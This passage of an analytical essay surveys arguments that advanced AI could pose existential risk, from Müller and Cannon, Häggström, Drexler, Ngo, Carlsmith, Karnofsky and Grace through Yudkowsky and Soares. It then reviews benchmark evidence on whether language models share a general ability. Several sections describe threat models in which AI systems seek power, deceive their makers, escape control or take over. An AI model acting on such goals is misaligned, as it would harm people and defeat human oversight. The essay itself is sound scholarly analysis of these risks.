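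Müller and Cannon then try using the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If both mean general intelligence, premise 2 looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, and a machine that exceeds people in every domain should be able to do so too. Even someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to reject that goal. If both mean instrumental intelligence, premise 1 looks doubtful. AlphaGo is already superhuman at finding means to an end, but it threatens nobody, because it deals only with positions on a board. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and consider its electricity supply or its opponent's psychology. They call this changing the "frame" of a problem, and regard it as a feature of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining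 the problem and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

Müller and Cannon's best illustration is a list of thoughts that a vastly improved AlphaGo could or couldn't have if the standard argument is right. It could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but it could never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it could have the first two thoughts but not the third. Defenders could reply that no goal is really better than any other, so there is nothing further to realise, but Müller and Cannon object that the argument's proponents have neither stated nor justified that assumption.

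The objection concerns what a machine must be able to do to be dangerous, and whether that ability would also change its goals, so its strength does not depend on whether human minds contain one general ability or hundreds of modules.

### The reply that means–end reasoning is enough

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. In the standard story, the paperclip machine only looks for ways to get more paperclips. If the best ways lie outside the factory, its search includes looking there. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

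He accepts that such a machine could question its goal, and occasionally might. But, like Soares's cancer-curing machine, it would judge any new goal by the one it already has, so it would nearly always keep the old one. He describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the first machine complies, the other will maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip machine would then rewrite its goal for the sake of paperclips.

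Häggström explains the missing thoughts on the list in a similar way. Greater intelligence makes a machine less likely to believe that the Moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If a machine measures value only in games of Go won, the claim that killing everyone is bad is also false by that measure, provided the number of wins stays the same. The machine could work out that killing people violates the Ten Commandments or reduces the world's happiness, but it would have no reason to care.

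This reply fails if a very demanding form of moral realism is true, in which there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and discovering it compels the agent to act on it. Häggström is sceptical of this combination but doesn't claim to have refuted it. Even if it holds, a machine that reflects on its goals might not be safe for humans, because the true morality might favour replacing them with something that experiences more pleasure. This is a difficulty for Müller and Cannon, who think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it.

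Häggström seems to be right about a machine with a fixed final goal. But he admits that assuming a machine can have such a goal is somewhat circular, and he doubts whether people have them. A machine trained on human writing might also have a jumble of inclinations and revise them as it thought about them. Häggström mentions Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that a machine's goals might drift towards one of a few end points, in which case developers would have to give it starting goals that would drift towards a good one. The fact that such a machine would not be single-minded like the paperclip-maker is no reason to trust it.

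The exchange shows that the argument can rest on a weaker assumption about intelligence than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence suggests. A machine could be mediocre at poetry or moral philosophy and still be dangerous, provided it was good at finding ways to achieve its goals in whatever domains give it power over people. Whether a single system must have all of that ability is a further question.

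### Drexler's many services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could be general and superintelligent as a whole without any single part having to be an agent with long-term plans of its own. He expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. One service would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do almost anything people wanted.

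Like Chollet, Drexler separates the ability to learn from competence, and a machine could have either without the other. Developers can train a system in one place and supply the finished product elsewhere, so an expert service needn't keep learning while it works.

He also uses the orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, it can have a small one, such as finishing a translation within an hour on a fixed amount of computing power. A system with that goal has little use for the rest of the world's resources.

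Drexler drops the assumption of a single general agent and rejects the goals premise as a prediction about AI in general, but he keeps the headroom premise. He also keeps a form of intelligence explosion, in which services that automate AI research would speed it up without any machine rewriting itself. He still sees risks, because people could use powerful services to do harm and could choose to build agents anyway.

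The main doubt about this proposal is whether the services would stay bounded. The essay *general intelligence is not that definite* argues that a system can do impressive mathematics only if it can reorganise almost any part of its own thinking. Restricting it to a fixed set of ideas would cripple it, and if it invented its own ideas, its makers could not tell how it worked from its original design. The essay relies on intuition and analogy and includes the caveat that such universal claims are risky, but mathematicians do seem to work this way, thinking with concepts they once had to learn. If the essay is right, Drexler's model is much more plausible for translation than for original research, and it is the research services that would drive progress.

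### Ngo's two routes to general ability

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo defines intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, and distinguishes two ways to build intelligent machines. In the task-based approach, developers train systems for each task separately, much as engineers had to find a different way of using electricity for each purpose. In the generalisation-based approach, a system trains on some tasks and can then do others with little or no further training. His examples from AI are GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that were trained to predict text and turned out to have various other abilities.

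Ngo expects the task-based approach to work well where data is plentiful. He doubts that it could produce a good chief executive, because the job covers too many kinds of problem and the results of a decision may take years to appear. A machine could do that job only by applying skills it had learned from other tasks.

Ngo argues that training on one set of tasks can produce competence at very different ones, and his main evidence is humans. Evolution shaped our ancestors for life in small groups of hunter-gatherers, yet their descendants run companies and prove theorems. This is Soares's argument from unfamiliar domains without its most disputed step, the claim that a single ability is at work in algebra, law and programming. Ngo's weaker claim is compatible with both Dehaene's account of reading and Cosmides and Tooby's account of improvisation.

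The human example shows that such generalisation can happen, but not how quickly machines will achieve it. In a written conversation with Yudkowsky in late 2021, Ngo said he had once found it fairly compelling that AI would advance very quickly because humans had done so by biological standards. After looking into the details, he thought that a sharp cultural shift was partly responsible for the human advance, and that AI training would have no equivalent. Yudkowsky replied that AI has other advantages, since developers may be able to run more and more of a system, whereas nobody can enlarge brains or join them together. He also argued that if the rise of human intelligence involved one odd threshold, the rise of AI will probably involve others.

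Ngo answered that people will fill in for whatever AI can't yet do, which should make its effects more gradual. Human ancestors had no such help, and he suggested that they too would have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had been around to teach them its culture. Yudkowsky partly agreed, and said that something like this was why he expected little effect on GDP until AI could bypass the human economy. In his view, economic figures could look ordinary until shortly before people lost control, so gradual economic effects wouldn't be reassuring.

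Ngo's argument starts with intelligence, then adds separate claims that intelligent machines will be agents with large-scale goals, that those goals will conflict with what people want, and that the machines will be able to take control.

### Carlsmith's three properties

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to state the argument without the concept of general intelligence. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he completed in 2021 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and updated in 2022, is about systems with three properties:

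- advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or business and military strategy;
- agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world;
- strategic awareness: those models represent reasonably accurately what the system could gain from having power over people and its environment.

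The words "some set of tasks" make this much less demanding than Bostrom's definition. A system could qualify even if it were worse than people at most things. It need not have improved itself or appeared suddenly. A collection of Drexler's services could also qualify if it planned as a whole.

Carlsmith then breaks the argument into six steps and gives a probability for each, on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

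1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use (40%).
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).
5. The problem will grow until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power (40%).
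6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these gives about 5%, though in 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Little of his uncertainty is about whether machines can be capable enough. If step 1 were certain and the other figures stayed the same, the total would rise only from 5% to about 8%, compared with about 13% if step 3 were certain. Most of the early writers' evidence about evolution and human minds bears on step 1.

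Carlsmith still uses the human comparison, but as background that his formal steps don't depend on. He introduces the subject by observing that humans control their environment to a degree that no other species does, and he attributes this to a set of cognitive abilities that includes planning, communication and cultural learning. Step 5 of his argument is a version of the power premise, though, and he gives it a probability of only 40%.

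### Copies no smarter than people

One can also leave out the headroom premise. In Podchaser's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, says one can make the entire case for extreme concern while assuming that AI will never be smarter than the most capable humans. There would still be an enormous number of AI systems, because people can copy them. The copies could work on making AI more efficient, which would make room for more copies.

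Karnofsky's version is hard to dismiss by arguing that intelligence has a natural ceiling. It depends on how much each copy costs to run and how well the copies work together. The copies would also need a reason to act against people, so this version relies on the goals premise as much as the others do.

### Grace's list of gaps

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, set out the case for AI catastrophe as she understood it and then listed its gaps. The case is that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, that their goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and that such systems would be able to take control of the future. It does not include the generality premise, and human evolution appears only as one of the reasons for expecting AI to become overwhelmingly capable very quickly.

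Many of her objections concern the idea of a goal. A thermostat has a goal in a much weaker sense than a system that would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The argument requires something closer to the stronger sense, but businesses may not want such systems. If all-out maximisers tend to do things their users hate, buyers have a reason to prefer something milder, such as a machine built out of a huge number of if-then reflexes that could keep a house tidy without ever looking for new ways to do so.

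She also doubts that value is as fragile as Yudkowsky claimed. He had argued that a future designed without the human dislike of boredom might consist of one good moment endlessly repeated. Grace says that people make omissions like this when they write down human values from memory, much as a child drawing a face may forget the nose, but AI systems that learn from photographs hardly ever produce faces without noses. The comparison is good, but a system's values are harder to check than a face because they would have to apply to situations that have never arisen. Grace acknowledges that a system might also only pretend to have the values its makers wanted.

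Grace's objections about power draw on the cultural account of human success. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. She infers that a machine somewhat cleverer than any person would probably not produce better weapons than a whole society does. Being twice as clever would not give it technology twice as good either. If people paid it wages, it could buy a larger share of the same technology everyone else buys. But Grace thinks AI will probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, so this objection has more bearing on how AI would gain power than on whether it is likely to.

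The objection most relevant to intelligence concerns corporations, which pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things that no individual can. Grace says that if the argument were sound as stated, corporations should have destroyed the world. Anyone who replies that corporations consist of people and are not intelligent or coherent enough makes superior intelligence essential to the argument again, and has to say what kind and how much. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but sees no way to establish that it is overwhelmingly likely.

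### The 2025 book and other recent versions

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as two kinds of work. Prediction is working out what will happen, and steering is choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. Good predictors who see the same evidence tend to agree, but good steerers may aim for completely different outcomes. This conveys the idea behind orthogonality without using the paperclip example. They define a superintelligence as a system much better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering, and they think disaster is overwhelmingly likely unless people stop trying to build one.

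The definition is similar to Yudkowsky's "efficient cross-domain optimization" but simpler, and it too makes no assumption about how the work gets done. Yet the book's first chapter, "Humanity's Special Power", identifies that power as the generality of human intelligence. Of the later versions, the book is the closest to Soares's four claims of 2015. It also uses human evolution to predict that training will give AI systems goals their makers did not choose.

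*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, uses only two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then classifies the ways humanity might survive. Scientific obstacles could stop AI from becoming that powerful, humanity could ban the research, the systems' goals could keep them from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Neither premise uses the word "intelligence". This makes the argument easy to follow, but the first premise has to cover everything earlier writers said about feasibility, headroom and power. David Thorstad, another philosophical critic, has concentrated on the assumption that capability will grow explosively.

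Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a moderate version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He thinks abstract reasoning about incentives can't prove that powerful AI will seek power, but that a combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability would be dangerous whatever the exact cause.

| Version | What the danger requires | Old premises dropped or weakened | What the case depends on most |
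|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Misused services, or a decision to build agents | No single general system; no bad goals by default | Whether services stay bounded |
| Ngo | Agents whose skills carry over to new tasks | Generality reduced to generalisation; short path weakened by 2021 | Agency and misaligned goals |
| Carlsmith | Advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness | Generality and short path dropped from the formal steps | Difficulty of alignment, and scale of the damage |
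| Karnofsky | Very many copies at the level of the best humans | Headroom dropped | Cheap copying and coordination |
| Grace's basic case | Superhuman, goal-directed systems | Generality dropped | Strong goal-directedness |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Superhuman prediction and steering | None dropped | Goals that training produces |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Extreme power | Intelligence not mentioned | Both premises, taken whole |

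### Generality returns as generalisation

The short-path premise is now largely optional, because people can point to progress in machine learning as evidence that capable machines are feasible, without knowing how quickly humans evolved from apes. The generality premise has been harder to drop, and is now the claim that machines will be able to apply skills learned on some tasks to very different ones.

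Carlsmith's version shows why this claim is hard to do without. Developers can train a system to plan a research project, because they can tell it whether the plan was good. They won't deliberately give it practice at taking over the world. So to seek power successfully, a system must apply what it has learned about planning to deception, escape and acquiring resources, in circumstances that differ from its training. A system that was expert at a few power-granting tasks but couldn't extend that skill to other tasks would meet the first of Carlsmith's conditions and might still be easy to contain.

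The exchange about orthogonality leaves the same issue unresolved. Häggström shows that a machine could consider actions outside a game of Go without becoming wiser about its goals. But AlphaGo evaluates only moves within the game, and its skill at finding means to an end does not explain what would make it consider anything else. Müller and Cannon were right to ask for an explanation, though probably wrong to think it must involve reflection on goals.

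Framing the argument in terms of generalisation also removes the need for a sharp line between general and narrow minds. *general intelligence is not that definite* argues that nobody could draw such a line in a principled way, because thinking consists of finding and using helpful components, and there is no end to them. It still considers one threshold natural and worth worrying about, the creation of an AI smarter than humanity. A footnote concedes that there seems to be some unity to being good at things, which this view has trouble explaining.

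The new claim is easier to test than the old one. Researchers can't rerun human evolution, but they can train a system on one set of tasks and test separately whether its skills and its intended goals carry over to another set.

Garfinkel worried about justification drift, but people who were simply rationalising would probably have stayed as confident as before. Among those who dropped the old premises, Carlsmith's figures came to about 5%, Häggström put the risk over the next hundred years at about 10%, and Grace concluded only that concern is reasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares, who have kept the old premises, remain close to certain.

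## Whether AI systems show a general ability

Until recently, researchers could test the generality premise only on humans. They can now also test it on hundreds of language models, some of which can write software, answer legal questions and work on open problems in mathematics. Researchers can give all the models the same tests and, at least for the openly published ones, learn a good deal about how each was built.

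One model can now do useful work in many fields. As with people, it is much less clear whether this breadth comes from one ability or from many separately trained ones. It is also much less clear how well the model handles tasks unlike any in its training.

### How factor analysis works

Researchers usually look for a common source with factor analysis, a statistical method that psychologists developed for human test scores. It measures how well one underlying score, or a few, can stand in for many separate results. The figures in this table are invented to show the idea:

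| Invented model | Mathematics | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 80 |

Models in this table that do well at one subject tend to do well at the others. Mathematics correlates at 0.8 with each of the other subjects, and coding correlates at 0.6 with law. A single overall score for each model, a weighted average of its three results, accounts for about 82% of the variation in the table. The other 18% comes from departures from this pattern, such as C scoring higher than D at coding. If the three columns had been unrelated, the best overall score would have accounted for only a third of the variation. Analysts call the overall score a factor or a principal component, depending on the method. Like the human g factor, it describes differences between test-takers rather than what any one of them can do.

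### The common factor in benchmark scores

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, reading and writing, and knowledge. Models that scored well on one test tended to score well on the others, and the analysis found a general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that this factor accounts for 65.6% of the variation, and that Ilić and Gignac could not get an acceptable fit from a statistical model with a separate ability for each kind of test.

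Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, had reached a different answer. Across 29 models they found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX scored highest on language modelling but were mediocre on the other two. The factors were not independent, though, and comprehension and reasoning had a correlation of 0.51. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that such conflicts arise partly because nobody has a set of tests broad enough to cover the relevant abilities, and that psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for humans.

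Later studies mostly found one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. It treats this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, since many of them may measure the same thing. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) also found 75%, for eight tests in Danish. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the highest figures, with 90% for five benchmarks and only 19 models, and 93% for four benchmarks.

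Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has the broadest collection of tests. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the largest component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. The benchmarks range from graduate-level science questions to video games and engineering design, yet their weights on this component are all positive and fairly even. Many models had not taken many of the tests, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from models with similar results, which may have made the results look somewhat more uniform than they are.

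| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation in the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | Tasks from the HELM benchmark | 33% of the variation that tests share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About 50% |

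These shares are not directly comparable. Even if the tests were unrelated, the largest component would account for at least a fifth of the variation with five tests, but could account for as little as a thirtieth with thirty. Epoch's 50% may therefore be the more impressive result.

Epoch AI now calculates its Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks. The index places models and benchmarks on one scale by comparing results wherever the same models were tested on different benchmarks. A model's index score predicts its individual results well, which is evidence of a general ability. A high score alone is not evidence of one, because the index assumes a single dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.79 between the rankings on two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. If each subject depended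 on a separate ability, the second figure should be much lower than the first.

The scale works less well when it includes people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to add human performance but finds that some tasks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty fits both. One number may therefore rank language models quite accurately, because they have similar designs and training, but still measure generality poorly across different kinds of minds. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that the size of a step on Epoch's index, as with IQ, depends on modelling assumptions, so a ten-point gain need not mean the same thing at both ends of the scale.

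### One ability or a bigger budget

The scores in the table, and the factor that explains 82% of their variation, could arise even if nothing a model learned from one subject helped with another. For example, the four invented models could have come out in successive years from a company whose budget kept growing, so that each year it bought more mathematics problems, code and legal documents to train on.

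In what Epoch calls the "contingent" explanation, developers improve each ability through separate work because customers want all of them. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. Epoch points out that both explanations would lead to nearly the same benchmark scores.

Time accounts for some of the correlation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so scores on benchmarks that cover a long period tend to correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removes the steady upward trend over time and finds that all the correlations remain positive. Release date therefore can't be the whole explanation, but computing power still could be, because companies often release a large model and a small one in the same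 month, and the large one is usually better at everything. Burnell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between comprehension and the logarithm of a model's parameter count (the number of adjustable values in its network). Ilić and Gignac also found that larger models scored higher, with diminishing returns. In their subtitle they ask whether the results indicate "artificial general intelligence or achievement", much as a child's marks may reflect schooling more than talent.

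But computing power is a different kind of shared input from specialised data. If a developer trains a larger model on the same ordinary web text, and it improves at law, code and arithmetic without any separate work on them, the extra computing power has produced something general. Epoch gives a roughly similar example, in which models that learned only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. So not every correlation with size is evidence against a general ability.

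Evidence for the contingent explanation comes from a smaller component that Epoch found after removing the main factor. This component favours agentic work, such as operating a computer, over vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding but had not invested similarly in advanced mathematics, where its models were not exceptional. The component is only borderline significant, and Epoch treats it as weak evidence. Epoch thinks developers' heavy spending on training environments for particular industries may be stronger evidence, because developers would have less reason to buy them if skills transferred freely.

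*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* finds a different division, which separates two tests of mathematics. With the main factor removed, competition mathematics is grouped with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic problems are grouped with short programming tasks. The correlation between the school arithmetic and the science questions is −0.80. Subtracting an overall score always produces some negative correlations, but they are not usually this large. The sample is 19 models, so the pattern could easily change.

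Epoch doubts there is any limit in principle to how many tasks a developer can train for, so a contingent system could still become very capable. But developers would have to train for each improvement separately. This matters for alignment risk because a system whose skills do not carry over to other tasks would be less likely to accidentally become good at escaping control.

### Research mathematics and simple games

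Some unevenness in ability is much larger than the difference between Claude and its competitors. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and completed the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. Yet the same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that ordinary people can learn without instructions. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, calls this score scandalously bad by human standards but scandalously good compared with other models, since GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% three months earlier.

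Part of the gap came from the way the test was run. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened when Sol could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and summarise old material instead of losing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3% and compares it with 7.8%, which would be a fivefold gain rather than a threefold one. OpenAI was probably comparing it with Sol's 13.3% on the public games, whereas the 7.8% came from unpublished games. Either way, Sol had scored much lower because it lost its earlier reasoning, but memory did not explain the whole weakness.

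Time horizons also differ between fields. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. In 2025 it compared several kinds of work and found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were tens of times shorter than those for software and mathematics. A single figure for a model's time horizon is usually based on software tasks, so it is a poor guide to how the model performs on other kinds of work.

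By late 2026 the remaining gaps were harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 difficult jobs in several fields. It turned a small keyboard into a games console without public instructions. It also chose a research question about company registration fees, found natural experiments in Colorado and the United Kingdom, and wrote a paper that Mollick judged close to a real contribution. But the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. It also failed to preregister its methods, although he had asked it to. A website it built about a poetry course was accurate but joyless, and the model did not detect this. These are one user's impressions, but they suggest weaknesses of judgement that appear in many fields,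 rather than an inability to handle particular subjects.

AI systems may also be improving at physical skills, long a standard example of what machines lack. Anthropic claims, in an announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that the model can control robots on tasks for which it was never explicitly trained, and that it beat most purpose-built systems on a simulated two-armed robot. If outside researchers confirm this, it will be better evidence of a general ability than another high score in mathematics, because moving an arm is so unlike writing text. However, the model could still have had relevant experience without being explicitly trained on these tasks.

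### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition, come closest to directly testing how systems handle unfamiliar tasks. In the first two versions, a system is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second.

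A high score on such puzzles need not come from general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, trained only on ARC data for about four hours on one chip. Its designers built the grids' two-dimensional layout into the model. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in the first version of the benchmark, but only about 17% in the second, as Goldfeder and colleagues would expect of a specialist. Large models may have a related problem. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), from the foundation that runs the tests, concluded that their reasoning was still limited by what their knowledge covered, and that this created new ways for a benchmark to be contaminated.

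ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is harder to prepare for. It puts the system into a game with no instructions or stated goal. The system has to explore, work out what its actions do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 game environments, while the best AI model at launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score at launch was slightly higher, at 0.51%.

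These are not percentages of games solved. The score for each level is:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Under the launch rules, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. The squared penalty gives early models lower scores than a simple count of completed levels would, but it prevents a system from scoring well by trying everything.

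| Reported in 2026 | System | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Official launch test | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% |
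| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |

The two September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and differ because each was measured with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the record when it grows too long. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best Standard result. With so little hidden reasoning to preserve, most of that gain presumably came from a fuller record of earlier moves.

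The Standard harness is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same tools. The adapter seems fairer for judging whether a system can master an unfamiliar game, since human players can remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. Chollet made a similar distinction in July, when he accepted general settings available to every customer but ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark. Scores from custom harnesses can be very misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness hand-designed for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

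With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Beating the median is easier than beating the second-best of ten. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to remain a difference between people and machines.

It is harder to tell how unfamiliar the games were. The individual test games were unpublished, but developers had known the format since March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check by Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of interactive puzzle games, called Witness. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It identified the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model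 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on puzzle games as a genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

The December figures come from a small news outlet. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that the foundation plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a computer.

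### How the older predictions fared

Soares, writing for MIRI in 2015, called general intelligence a real phenomenon that people "cannot yet replicate in code". He attributed a rival view to Hanson, which implied that computers would never acquire general intelligence and "become significantly more useful". That prediction has failed, because a model that writes software, does original mathematics and learns new games is far more useful than a collection of chess and driving programs, however it works internally.

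Soares was less accurate about how developers would achieve this breadth. He expected intelligence to be something people would "comprehend and program into machines", but most of the breadth came from training very large networks whose workings developers only partly understand. Cosmides and Tooby were right that improvisational intelligence would not be easy to design. They did not foresee how far training could replace design, though their claim that flexibility requires many specialised mechanisms may still be true of the trained networks.

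Hanson's own argument, that capability depends mainly on a large stock of knowledge, fits the evidence better than the prediction Soares attributed to him. Language models needed an enormous amount of text, and *ARC Prize 2025* found that their reasoning was tied to what they knew. But they learned from that text rather than from facts entered by hand, as in Lenat's Cyc project. The cultural account included no clear forecast about machine generality, but it also fits this evidence, since the models' breadth comes largely from what people wrote.

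Drexler expected general capability to come from many bounded services. So far, customers have mostly chosen large models meant to do everything, and have used specialised systems less. Companies can still use one broad model to provide many limited services, so Drexler's proposal for keeping AI manageable does not depend entirely on his forecast.

### Results that would count

Epoch suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for, and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. If they did, that would support the deep explanation. This is difficult to test because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. Benchmark designers also get more attention when the best models fail, so well-known tests are a biased sample.

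A controlled experiment would be more informative. A developer could take two copies of the same model and train one further on programming alone and the other, with the same amount of computing, on material it had already seen. If the first copy then became better at law, unfamiliar games and controlling a robot, that would be good evidence of a shared ability. If it improved only at programming and closely related skills such as formal logic, the common factor in benchmark scores would seem much more likely to result from developers spending on many skills at once.

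ARC-AGI-4 offers a less controlled version of this test if the foundation tests models whose training finished before anyone outside knew the format. A high score from such a model, with only general-purpose memory settings, would be strong evidence of a general ability. A low initial score would be weaker evidence against one, because designers choose tasks that current models do badly on. The case against a general ability would be stronger if scores then rose quickly once developers could prepare models for the format, while the same models barely improved on private tests of other kinds.

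## Whether quick evolution means that intelligence is easy to build

Before anyone had built a capable AI system, the best evidence that people could build one was that evolution had produced human intelligence. Chalmers used this evidence to argue that if evolution could produce human-level intelligence, as it did, then people can produce AI before long, by which he meant within centuries. He reasoned that people should be able to do this much faster than evolution because they have intelligence and foresight, which evolution lacks.

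The short-path premise, unlike Chalmers's argument, depends on how quickly intelligence evolved. The quick step from ape-level to human minds is evidence, at most, about how much work engineers would have left once they could build something like an ape.

### The argument from 2.8 million years

Soares's reply for MIRI to critics who expected the algorithms to defeat programmers for centuries has three steps:

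1. The genus *Homo* separated from other genera only 2.8 million years ago.
2. That is a very short time for natural selection, yet it was enough to produce the mental advantages that humans have.
3. So whatever sets humans apart from less intelligent species is not extremely complicated, and the building blocks must already have existed in apes.

A critic could answer that the building blocks themselves might take centuries to reproduce. Soares found this hard to believe of mouse-level intelligence, given how quickly AI was advancing. That may have been a reasonable view in 2015, but it relies on the progress of AI research rather than on evolution.

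Soares also hoped that a "relatively short list of key insights" would be enough for engineers. The claim that the human modifications were "not extremely complicated" gives this hope only limited support, because simple things can be hard to find. A six-digit code is short, but someone who doesn't know it may need a million guesses. Evolution found the modifications by starting from a working ape brain, which engineers did not have. The main modification might also have been an increase in size, in which case engineers would need more hardware and no new insight.

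### Brains that grew as they improved

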